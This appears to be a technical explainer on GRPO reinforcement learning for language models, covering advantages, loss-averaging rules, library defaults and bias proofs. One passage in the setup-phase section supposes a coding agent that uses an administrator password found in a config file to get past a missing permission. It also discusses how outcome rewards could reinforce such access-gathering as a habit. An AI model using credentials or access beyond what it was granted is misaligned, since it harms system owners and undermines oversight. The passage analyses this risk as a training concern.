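# Token averaging and length normalization in group-relative policy optimization

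## How one outcome score updates every token of an episode

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. The model attempts the same task several times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes attempts like the better ones more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The usual choice at the time was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When applied to language models, PPO typically needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops that network and compares the attempts with one another instead, which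 saves a lot of memory. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's later popularity to this efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO.

In the simplest and most common setting, each attempt is scored once, at the end. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. DeepSeek capped outputs at 1,024 tokens in the 2024 experiments, and *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, allowed 20,480. The algorithm has to turn the single score into an adjustment for each token.

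### Policies, episodes and outcome rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the learner as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this description to language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its token limit.

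An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. For a mathematics question, the episode is a single response. For an agent that runs commands or calls tools, it is the whole chain of model outputs and replies from the environment. The same formulas apply in both cases. For example, *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using model on mathematics, applies GRPO to entire chains.

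An outcome reward is one score given at the end of an episode, with no separate scores for good or bad steps along the way. DAPO's rule is typical, giving +1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 if it does not. Liu and colleagues use 1 and 0. The original DeepSeek experiments used a trained reward model, but rules have since become common wherever a program can check the result. In software, for example, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which combines GRPO with a rule that compares the model's solution to the known correct patch.

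### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average over all the episodes that the model might generate. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\tau$ for an episode, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The expected reward is then the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all episodes, and its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest, is

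$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Summing over every possible episode is infeasible, but the last expression is an average, which we can estimate by sampling. The logarithm also corrects for how often each episode is sampled. Because $\nabla\log p$ equals $\nabla p$ divided by $p$, an episode that the model produces more often contributes proportionally less each time it appears.

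The probability of an episode is a product: the probabilities of the model's tokens, multiplied by the probabilities of whatever the environment sends back. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, and what remains is one term per token that the model generated:

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

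where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient of a log-probability is called the score. Each generated token has a score, and the score of an episode is the sum of the scores of its tokens. (The word has nothing to do with the mark that a grader gives; that is the reward.)

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert interprets the resulting update as the product of the score, which is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and a number for how good the result was. The update therefore raises the log-probability of what the model did in proportion to how well it turned out.

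With rewards of 1 and 0 this rule has an awkward feature, since a success pushes its tokens up and a failure pushes nothing at all. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, some reference level of reward, so that results above it push up and results below it push down. As long as $b$ does not depend on the token sampled at that point, the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the expected score is zero:

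$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so pushing one token up always pushes others down.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, whether to run the tests before editing, and a single parameter (the log-odds of running them) controls it. The agent runs the tests half the time, so the score is +0.5 when it runs them and −0.5 when it does not. Running them always leads to a reward of 1, and skipping them to 0. With no baseline, the update is 0.5 when the agent runs the tests and 0 when it skips them, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is 0.25 in both cases, since 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5) both equal 0.25. The baseline removes the variance without changing the average. People use baselines to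 reduce variance, though real cases are less tidy and a badly chosen baseline can even increase it.

### The advantage in GRPO

GRPO takes its baseline from the other attempts. For each task it samples a group of $G$ episodes (64 per question in DeepSeek's experiments, 16 in DAPO's) and uses the group's mean reward as the reference level. The advantage of episode $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

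If four episodes have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Liu and colleagues recommend not dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the standard deviation. In Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 4*, the formula divides by $G$, which gives exactly ±1 for this group. The code on the same slides calls a PyTorch function that divides by $G-1$ by default, which gives about ±0.87. The difference shrinks as groups get larger.

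The group mean includes the episode's own reward, so it depends on what the model sampled, and the proof above does not strictly cover it. Liu and colleagues show that this only changes the scale of the advantage. If the standard deviation is left out, multiplying the advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the advantage computed from the mean of the *other* episodes, which is a valid baseline. In the group of four, ±0.5 becomes ±0.67. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor.

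Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage independent of the reward's scale, so DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1 lead to the same normalized advantages as 1 and 0. But it also changes how much each task counts relative to the others. In a group of sixteen with a single success, that success has an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each success in an evenly split group. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5 with rewards of 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues regard this extra weight on very hard and very easy tasks as a bias. Lambert is less sure, since a rare success on a hard task may be exactly what a model should learn from.

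If every episode in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. DAPO therefore discards such groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full.

The loss multiplies each token's advantage by a probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the episode. Like PPO, GRPO clips this ratio to a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, so a token whose probability has already moved past the edge in the desired direction is not pushed further. At the first update after sampling, the two models are the same and the ratio equals 1, so each token's gradient, before any averaging, is its advantage times the gradient of its log probability. DAPO makes sixteen updates per round of sampling, but DeepSeek made only one, so clipping had no effect in DeepSeek's experiments. The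 original GRPO loss also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but DAPO, AgentMath, and Liu and colleagues omit this penalty.

### One advantage for every token

The advantage $\hat A_i$ is indexed by episode, not by token, so every token in an episode gets the same value regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome. In a successful episode, that value is positive, even for punctuation and for a wrong turn that the model later had to undo. In a failed episode, it is negative, even for tokens in the first nine tenths of the work if that part was flawless.

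Training still works because it compares episodes with each other. Suppose all four episodes in the group above begin with the same token. They share a prompt, so the gradient of that token's log-probability is the same in each. The advantages sum to zero, so if the four episodes count equally, their updates to that token cancel. If the token opens both successes but only one of the failures, two updates raise its probability and one lowers it. Over many groups, steps associated with success become more likely, while the probabilities of irrelevant steps change in no consistent direction. In any single group, however, an irrelevant step that happened to occur in the successful episodes gains as much as a decisive one, and it takes many samples for such coincidences to average out.

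Credit can also be assigned more finely, as in PPO, which uses a second network to compute a separate advantage for each token. DeepSeek also tried a version of GRPO in which a trained model grades each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized grades from that point onward. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks, this version did better than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. However, it needs a reliable step grader, which is hard to train because even carefully annotated data contains many errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded reasoning steps, are wrong. An outcome reward is much easier to design because it only has to recognize a good final result.

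### The setup phase

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in an unfamiliar repository. It lists the directories and opens a dozen files. The test suite won't start, so the agent installs two missing packages and tries again until it can reproduce the failure. Then it changes three lines, the tests pass, and the episode earns a reward of 1. Everything before the change belongs to the setup phase, meaning the early steps that earn no reward themselves but prepare for later ones. Setup could easily take up 1,900 of the episode's 2,000 tokens. If the episode's advantage is +1, each of those 1,900 tokens gets an advantage of +1, the same as each of the 100 tokens that fixed the bug.

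Training should reinforce this kind of preparation, since an agent that never learned it would be editing code blind. But setup can also mean obtaining access. If the agent lacks a permission rather than a package, it might find an administrator's password in a configuration file, use it, and go on to pass the tests. An outcome reward that checks only the tests doesn't account for whether the agent should have used the password, or whether a narrower permission would have been enough. If wider access makes success even slightly more likely across the training tasks, the policy gradient favours acquiring it. The agent may then gather access or resources by habit, including on tasks that don't call for them. How far such a habit would spread from one kind of task to another is an empirical question, but we can calculate how strongly a given update reinforces it.

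That calculation also needs a rule for averaging the loss over tokens, because a batch contains episodes of very different lengths. GRPO averages within each episode and then across episodes, DAPO averages over all tokens at once, and Dr. GRPO, the variant Liu and colleagues propose, divides by a constant. How strongly does the update reinforce the early steps of a long, successful episode, and does the averaging rule change that?

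## Three ways to average the loss and the weight each gives a token

A training program differentiates a single number, which it computes by adding up the terms for all tokens and dividing the sum. Sequence averaging, token averaging and constant normalization differ only in the divisor. The divisor sets the per-token weight, the factor that multiplies a token's score in the update.

### The three objectives

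Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens the model generated in episode $i$. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the term for token $t$ of that episode, meaning its probability ratio times its advantage, with clipping. Sequence averaging, the original GRPO rule, takes the mean over the tokens of each episode and then the mean over the $G$ episodes. Without the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the objective is

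$$J_{\text{seq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{G\,L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t}.$$

*DAPO* replaces the two means with a single mean over all the tokens in the group:

$$J_{\text{tok}}=\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t}.$$

Constant normalization divides by a number $C$ that does not depend on the sampled lengths:

$$J_{\text{const}}=\frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t}.$$

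Liu and colleagues delete the factor $1/L_i$ in their formula, which is equivalent to setting $C=1$. For the code, they suggest setting $C$ to a constant such as the generation budget, the largest number of tokens an episode may contain. They note that other constants also work but change the size of the gradient.

When the probability ratio equals 1, the gradient of $\ell_{i,t}$ is the advantage times the token's score. The per-token weight is therefore the advantage times whatever stands in front of the token's term:

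$$w_i^{\text{seq}}=\frac{\hat A_i}{G\,L_i},\qquad w_i^{\text{tok}}=\frac{\hat A_i}{\sum_j L_j},\qquad w_i^{\text{const}}=\frac{\hat A_i}{G\,C}.$$

The position $t$ does not appear in any of these, so the first token of an episode has the same weight as the last. (In later updates on the same samples, the token's ratio multiplies this weight, and clipping can set it to zero.)

Multiplying by the length $L_i$ gives the total episode weight:

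$$W_i^{\text{seq}}=\frac{\hat A_i}{G},\qquad W_i^{\text{tok}}=\frac{\hat A_i\,L_i}{\sum_j L_j},\qquad W_i^{\text{const}}=\frac{\hat A_i\,L_i}{G\,C}.$$

Sequence averaging gives episodes with equal advantages the same total weight and divides each total evenly among the episode's tokens. Token averaging and constant normalization give tokens with equal advantages the same weight, so an episode's total weight grows in proportion to its length. No rule can equalize both the episode totals and the token weights unless the episodes are equally long.

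The same choice comes up throughout the GRPO family. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) writes ten methods as special cases of one objective and lists the weight each one uses. GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for a whole sequence, divides by the episode's own length, as GRPO does. CISPO, which changes how clipping works, divides by the total number of tokens, as DAPO does.

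### A group of four episodes

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same task four times. One attempt succeeds after 1,000 tokens, 800 of them setup, and another succeeds after 200. The two failures take 200 and 600 tokens. The group has 2,000 tokens, an average of 500 per attempt.

With rewards of 1 and 0, two successes and two failures again give advantages of ±1, or ±0.5 if we don't divide by the standard deviation. The table uses ±0.5 for constant normalization, as in Dr. GRPO, and ±1 for the other two rules. The constant $C$ is 1,000. Each cell gives the per-token weight, then the total episode weight.

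| Episode | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Constant normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 1,000 tokens | +0.00025; total +0.25 | +0.0005; total +0.5 | +0.000125; total +0.125 |
| Success, 200 tokens | +0.00125; total +0.25 | +0.0005; total +0.1 | +0.000125; total +0.025 |
| Failure, 200 tokens | −0.00125; total −0.25 | −0.0005; total −0.1 | −0.000125; total −0.025 |
| Failure, 600 tokens | −0.00042; total −0.25 | −0.0005; total −0.3 | −0.000125; total −0.075 |

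Under sequence averaging, a token in the short success has five times the weight of a token in the long success. The update also pushes down each token of the 600-token failure only a third as hard as each token of the 200-token failure. Both differences disappear under the other two rules. Under every rule, each setup token has the same weight as any other token in its episode, so the setup tokens account for four fifths of the episode's total weight.

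In the table, token averaging gives each token in the long failure the full −0.0005, the same as in the short one. Sequence averaging gives each token −0.00042 in the long failure and −0.00125 in the short one. The two kinds of weight are easy to confuse. In the chapter on loss averaging in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) correctly explains that a long response has more influence on the update under token averaging, but then blames token averaging, rather than sequence averaging, for spreading the penalty on a long wrong answer thinly over many tokens. Verma also presents this as the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove, but Liu and colleagues attribute that bias to dividing by the episode's own length.

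The columns for token averaging and constant normalization look different, but every entry in one is four times the matching entry in the other. In general, if $\bar L$ is the group's mean length and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its rewards, the ratio is

$$\frac{w_i^{\text{tok}}}{w_i^{\text{const}}}=\frac{C}{\sigma\,\bar L}=\frac{1000}{0.5\times 500}=4,$$

which is the same for all episodes in the group. Within one group, then, the two rules produce gradients that point in the same direction and differ only in length. With $C$ set to 500 and the same treatment of the standard deviation, they would be identical.

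Multiplying every weight by a common factor doesn't turn sequence averaging into either of the other two rules. A token's weight under sequence averaging is $\bar L/L_i$ times its weight under token averaging, which comes to 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.83 times for the four episodes. Tokens in an episode of average length get the same weight under both rules, while sequence averaging gives more weight to tokens in shorter episodes and less to those in longer ones. The main difference among the three rules is therefore whether a token's weight depends on the length of its own episode.

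This matters even for an opening token that all four attempts share. The updates to such a token still cancel under token averaging and constant normalization. Under sequence averaging, its four per-token weights sum to 0.00025 + 0.00125 − 0.00125 − 0.00042, or about −0.00017, so the update lowers the token's probability. This happens only because the attempts differ in length, since the token occurs in successes and failures alike. Fontana and colleagues prove the general result for any opening that several episodes share.

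The averaging rule also affects the loss shown on a training dashboard. At the first update, the value of the objective is the sum of the total episode weights. Under sequence averaging, this sum is always zero, however well the model is doing. Under token averaging, it is +0.2 for this group, but it would be −0.33 with the same rewards if the long success had taken 200 tokens instead of 1,000. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the loss does not indicate training progress. Under token averaging or constant normalization, its sign at the first update mostly depends on whether the successes or the failures were longer.

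### Dropping the standard deviation is a separate change

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes the division by the episode's length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation accounts for one factor of two in the table, and setting $C$ to twice the mean length accounts for the other.

The standard deviation is the same for every episode in a group, so removing it only changes how much one task counts relative to another. Dividing by the episode's length changes how long and short episodes of the same task compare.

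An implementation can drop either the division by episode length or the division by the standard deviation without dropping the other. DAPO stops dividing by each episode's length but keeps the standard deviation. According to the list by Fontana and colleagues, the version of GRPO used for DeepSeek-V3.2 drops the standard deviation but still divides by length. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, has a separate setting for each choice, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents. Selecting the Dr. GRPO loss in TRL changes the averaging, but the standard deviation stays until the user turns it off separately. TRL also has a middle option that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All tasks in an update then share the same divisor, so it no longer gives some tasks more weight than others.

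Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with the complete Dr. GRPO, which makes both deletions, so either one could explain a difference between their two runs.

### Which tokens go into the count

Token averaging also requires a definition of "all tokens". DAPO's formula, as printed, counts the tokens in one group. But an update normally covers many groups, and a program can instead count the tokens in the entire batch.

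Suppose the example has a second task, with four much longer episodes totalling 8,000 tokens and advantages of ±1. If the program averages within each group and then over the two tasks, a token in the first group gets a weight of 1/(2 × 2,000), or 0.00025, ignoring the sign. A token in the second group gets 1/(2 × 8,000), or about 0.00006. The weight no longer depends on the length of the token's own episode, but it still depends on how long episodes for that task tend to be. If the program instead averages over all tokens in the batch, every token gets 1/10,000, or 0.0001, and the second task's share of the update rises from half to four fifths. Averaging over the batch therefore matches constant normalization across the whole batch, not just within a single group, provided both treat the standard deviation in the same way.

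Splitting a batch to fit in memory can introduce a less visible error. A batch of long episodes often does not fit on a GPU, so the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and only then updates the model. The result is correct if the program divides every micro-batch's loss by the same number, but not if it computes a separate mean over tokens for each micro-batch and then averages those means.

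If the two longest of the original four episodes (1,000 and 600 tokens) go in one micro-batch and the two shortest (200 each) go in another, a token in the first micro-batch has a weight of 1/(2 × 1,600), or about 0.0003, and a token in the second has a weight of 1/(2 × 400), or 0.00125. Tokens in the short episodes count four times as much, even though the user asked for token averaging. With one episode per micro-batch, the weight is $\hat A_i/(4L_i)$, which is the same as sequence averaging.

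TRL's `bnpo` option averages over the local batch in this way. Hugging Face warns that its results may vary slightly with the local batch size, even if the overall batch size stays the same, and that with one episode per device the loss is equivalent to GRPO's. Two teams with the same algorithm and data could therefore train with different token weights if one uses a smaller local batch because its GPUs have less memory.

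The remedy is to divide the summed loss of each micro-batch by the token count of the whole batch, which the program can compute before the update because sampling has already finished. verl, the open-source training framework on which ByteDance and Tsinghua built DAPO, does this when the calling function supplies the count. Without that count, it divides by the number of tokens in the current micro-batch if there is only one worker, and stops with an error if there are several. A deprecated loss function in the same source file never passes the count, so the `token-mean` setting can average over either the whole batch or a micro-batch, depending on the calling function.

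Constant normalization requires the number of episodes but not the number of tokens. If micro-batches contain different numbers of episodes, the program has to count the episodes over the whole batch.

Excluded samples also affect the denominator. TRL can leave out episodes that hit the token limit, and NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes a multiplier that users can set to 0 to mask out an invalid sample. Suppose the program masks out the 600-token failure in our example after computing the advantages. If it counts only active tokens, the total drops from 2,000 to 1,400 and the weight of every remaining token rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0007. With sequence averaging, the weights similarly depend on whether the masked episode still counts towards $G$. When verl has to count the episodes itself, it skips those with no active tokens.

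### The line of code and the current defaults

In practice, the choice of rule can come down to one line of code. Programs store a batch of episodes as a rectangular table and fill the unused cells at the end of short rows with padding. A mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. Liu and colleagues point to a helper function, `masked_mean`, that averages the loss over the real tokens. Their fix replaces the count in its denominator with a constant:

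```python
(loss * mask).sum(axis=dim) / mask.sum(axis=dim)   # the episode's own length
(loss * mask).sum(axis=dim) / MAX_TOKENS           # a fixed number
```

They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They report that all five normalized the loss by response length, although the PPO objective as they write it sums over tokens without dividing by length. This mismatch existed even before DeepSeek published GRPO, and it means a team could choose PPO and still train with length normalization.

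Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a context always divides by the same number. Responses vary in length, so taking the mean over a response divides by a number that depends on its length. The pretraining habit would explain how several projects ended up with the same line of code.

That survey dates from March 2025, and the defaults in two of the five projects now look different. The setting is `loss_agg_mode` in verl and `loss_type` in TRL. The TRL entries come from the development documentation that Hugging Face published when version 1.6.0 was the stable release.

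| Rule | `loss_agg_mode` (verl) | `loss_type` (TRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | `seq-mean-token-mean` | `grpo` |
| Token averaging over the whole batch | `token-mean` (default) | `dapo` (default) |
| Token averaging over the local batch | `token-mean` when no count arrives | `bnpo` |
| Constant normalization | `seq-mean-token-sum` or `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `dr_grpo` |

Token averaging is the default in verl's policy-loss functions and in TRL. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, also offers it when `aggregation` is set to `token_mean`.

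With these defaults, someone who runs TRL's `GRPOTrainer` without changing anything gets DAPO's averaging rule, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Hugging Face advises against the option named `grpo` because of its length bias. When a paper reports that it trained a model "with GRPO" in one of these libraries, readers can't tell from the name how much weight the tokens of a long episode received.

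The value of $C$ in constant normalization depends on the implementation. TRL uses the maximum completion length, which defaults to 256 tokens. The `seq-mean-token-sum` option in verl divides only by the number of episodes, so $C$ is 1. The `-norm` version also divides by the width of the padded table unless the user supplies a number. If a program pads only to the longest response in each batch, that width changes between batches and $C$ is no longer constant. The comments in verl's code recommend setting a fixed value for this reason.

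### Why a constant factor hardly matters under AdamW

A fourfold difference in every weight sounds large, and under plain gradient descent it would be: each step would be four times as long. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, however, an optimizer that adjusts its step to the typical size of recent gradients. For each parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient:

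$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

After a correction for the first few steps, which we mark with a hat, the parameter moves by the learning rate times

$$\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, but that part does not involve the gradient.

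If every gradient of the run is multiplied by the same factor $\phi$, the average $m$ is multiplied by $\phi$ and $v$ by $\phi^2$. The square root of $v$ is then also multiplied by $\phi$, so the factor cancels when AdamW divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. Fontana and colleagues state this result for rewards, where doubling all of them leaves the training run essentially unchanged. Their proof works through the gradient, so it also applies to the constant $C$. Switching from $C=1{,}000$ to $C=4{,}000$ divides every gradient by four, and AdamW cancels the change.

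The cancellation requires, among other things, that $\epsilon$ be small compared with the gradients. PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$. If a parameter's gradient is typically $10^{-6}$, the PyTorch default shortens the step by about 1 percent, while $10^{-5}$ shortens it by a factor of eleven. In the second case, making $C$ ten times larger would shorten the step by almost another factor of ten. A very large $C$ can therefore slow training.

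The result can also fail when the loss includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model (the KL penalty). Scaling the rewards changes the reward part of the gradient but not the penalty, so the balance between them shifts. Changing $C$ also shifts the balance if the program adds the penalty separately. In the original GRPO loss, the penalty is inside the same average as the reward term, so a constant in front of that average scales both equally. TRL leaves the penalty out by default, so there is no balance to shift.

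Many programs also cap the overall size of the gradient before passing it to the optimizer, which the proof leaves out. TRL's default cap is 1. With $C=1$ the gradient is a thousand times larger than with $C=1{,}000$, so many more updates may hit the cap. The cap would shrink all of those gradients to the same size, whereas with $C=1{,}000$ they might keep their differences in size.

The result does not cover token averaging, because the proof requires the same factor at every step and token averaging divides by the number of tokens in the current batch, which changes between updates. Suppose most batches contain 100,000 tokens and one contains 200,000. Compared with constant normalization, token averaging halves the larger batch's gradient. With TRL's default of $\beta_2=0.999$, a single batch contributes only 0.1 percent to the running average $v$, so AdamW's scaling barely changes and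 the batch's contribution to that step stays at about half.

If the change lasts and all later batches contain 200,000 tokens, $v$ gradually adapts and the difference mostly cancels. This takes on the order of a thousand updates with $\beta_2=0.999$ and about twenty with 0.95, the value in an example by Fontana and colleagues.

How much the denominator varies depends largely on the number of episodes in an update. Each DAPO update contains 512 episodes. If their lengths were independent, with a standard deviation equal to the mean, the total length would typically vary by about 4 percent. With the eight episodes that TRL's defaults give on a single GPU, it would vary by about 35 percent. The real variation is probably larger in both cases, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths.

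AdamW cannot undo differences in token weight within an update, because the program sums the contributions of all episodes before the optimizer receives them. Under sequence averaging, a token in the 200-token success still has five times the weight of a token in the 1,000-token success.

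## Which averaging rule follows the gradient of expected reward

The goal of training is to increase expected reward, so the gradient of expected reward is the natural standard for judging the token weights. Each update is estimated from a limited number of sampled episodes and will differ somewhat from this gradient, so the test is whether a rule's updates match it on average.

Write $\hat g$ for the update from one batch and $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward. An averaging rule is unbiased if

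$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=c\,\nabla J(\theta),\qquad c>0,$$

where the expectation runs over all the batches the current model could generate and $c$ is fixed before sampling. Statisticians usually require $c=1$, but here the learning rate can absorb a constant factor. The factor does have to be the same for every task. If it varies, the sum over tasks generally points in a different direction from $\nabla J$.

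This definition applies to the first update after sampling, when the probability ratios equal 1, and covers only the gradient that the optimizer receives. AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so even an unbiased gradient does not move the parameters exactly along $\nabla J$.

### Constant normalization

Take one task and leave out the division by the standard deviation. Let $S_i=\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau_i)$ be the score of episode $i$, which is the sum of its token scores, and let $\bar R$ be the group's mean reward. Constant normalization gives the update

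$$\hat g=\frac{1}{GC}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,S_i.$$

Three facts determine its expectation. The policy gradient formula gives $\mathbb{E}[R_iS_i]=\nabla J$. The expected score is zero. And the rewards of the other episodes are independent of $S_i$, so for $j\neq i$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_jS_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[S_i]=0.$$

The group mean contains each reward with a factor of $1/G$. Only the episode's own reward survives, and $\mathbb{E}[\bar R\,S_i]=\nabla J/G$. Subtracting this from $\nabla J$ and adding up the $G$ episodes gives

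$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla J.$$

Including an episode's own reward in the baseline therefore shrinks the expected update by 1/4 in a group of 4 and by 1/64 in a group of 64, but doesn't change its direction.

Liu and colleagues use the fact that subtracting the group's mean reward is equivalent, up to scale, to subtracting a baseline computed from the other episodes, as in the older method REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. Neither the episode's length nor the standard deviation appears in their derivation, and they conclude that neither belongs in the objective.

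The policy gradient does not divide by episode length because the log-probability of an episode is a sum over its tokens. A 1,000-token episode has more terms than a 200-token one, and the gradient includes all of them without scaling them down. Dividing by length would instead give the gradient of the average log-probability per token.

The proof relies on independent sampling. In *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, Schwab (2026) warns that batches selected by completion time can violate this assumption. For example, a trainer that starts each update as soon as enough episodes have finished tends to receive the short ones first, and changing the denominator does not correct this.

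### Sequence averaging

Under sequence averaging, each episode's score is multiplied by $w=1/L$. The reward term causes no difficulty. Once an episode is sampled, its length is simply a property of that episode, so the policy gradient formula applies to $wR$ as it does to $R$, and $\mathbb{E}[wRS]=\nabla\mathbb{E}[wR]$. The baseline is where the proof breaks. Without the weight, its contribution was $b\,\mathbb{E}[S]=0$. With the weight it becomes $b\,\mathbb{E}[wS]=b\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[w]$, which is not zero if a change in the parameters can change how long episodes tend to be. The expected update for an episode is therefore

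$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(R-b)S\big]=\nabla\mathbb{E}[wR]-b\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[w].$$

The first term increases reward per token. The second pushes towards longer episodes, and a higher baseline makes this push stronger. When the baseline is the group mean, Schwab's proof for batches of independent samples still applies. In that case $b$ becomes the expected reward $J$ and the factor $(G-1)/G$ appears in front as before, so larger groups don't remove the bias.

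Suppose a task has three possible episodes. A quick success takes 200 tokens and has probability 1/4, a slow success takes 1,000 tokens and has probability 1/4, and a failure takes 400 tokens and has probability 1/2. Each episode has its own parameter, and the model samples an episode with probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The expected update to parameter $k$ is then $p_k(f_k-\bar f)$, where $p_k$ is the episode's probability, $f_k = w_k(R_k-b)$, and $\bar f$ is the expected value of $f$.

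The table gives the expected updates, scaled so that the failure's parameter always changes by −1. It leaves out the standard deviation.

| Averaging rule | Quick success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant normalization | +0.50 | +0.50 | −1 |
| Sequence averaging | +0.86 | +0.14 | −1 |
| Sequence averaging with no baseline | +1.17 | −0.17 | −1 |
| Token averaging, groups of 2 | +0.70 | +0.30 | −1 |
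| Token averaging, groups of 16 | +0.53 | +0.47 | −1 |

The two successes earn the same reward and are equally likely, so following the gradient of expected reward raises their probabilities equally. Sequence averaging raises the quick success's probability about six times as much as the slow one's. If the baseline is also removed, sequence averaging makes the slow success less likely, even though it always earns the full reward. Under constant normalization, removing the baseline would change only the variance of the gradient estimate.

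It is tempting to trace this bias to successes and failures having different lengths, since sequence averaging penalizes each token of a long failure only lightly. But Schwab proves that such a difference is not enough. If all successes have one length $L_+$ and all failures another length $L_-$, the expected update for the task is exactly

$$\Big(\frac{1-J}{L_+}+\frac{J}{L_-}\Big)\nabla J,$$

apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$. It points in the right direction whichever length is greater. The direction can go wrong only when lengths vary *among* the successes or *among* the failures, and when that variation is related to the scores. In the example, the two successes differ in length. Real episodes nearly always vary in this way, so the exception is mainly useful for locating the source of the bias.

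Without a baseline, sequence averaging maximizes reward per token rather than expected reward. Schwab shows that with the usual baseline, the expected update is generally not the gradient of any function. It is a gradient only if $\nabla J$ and $\nabla\mathbb{E}[w]$ are parallel everywhere or one of them vanishes, which is not the case in the three-episode task. With the baseline set to $\mathbb{E}[wR]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, the update would again maximize a definite quantity, the mean reward with each episode weighted in inverse proportion to its length. A model could raise that mean without solving more tasks.

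### Token averaging

Within a single group, token averaging and constant normalization produce updates in the same direction. Token averaging can still be biased when constant normalization is not, because the bias comes from averaging over groups. Token averaging divides by the number of tokens sampled, so updates from groups with many tokens are smaller. If those updates also tend to point in a particular direction, that direction gets too little weight.

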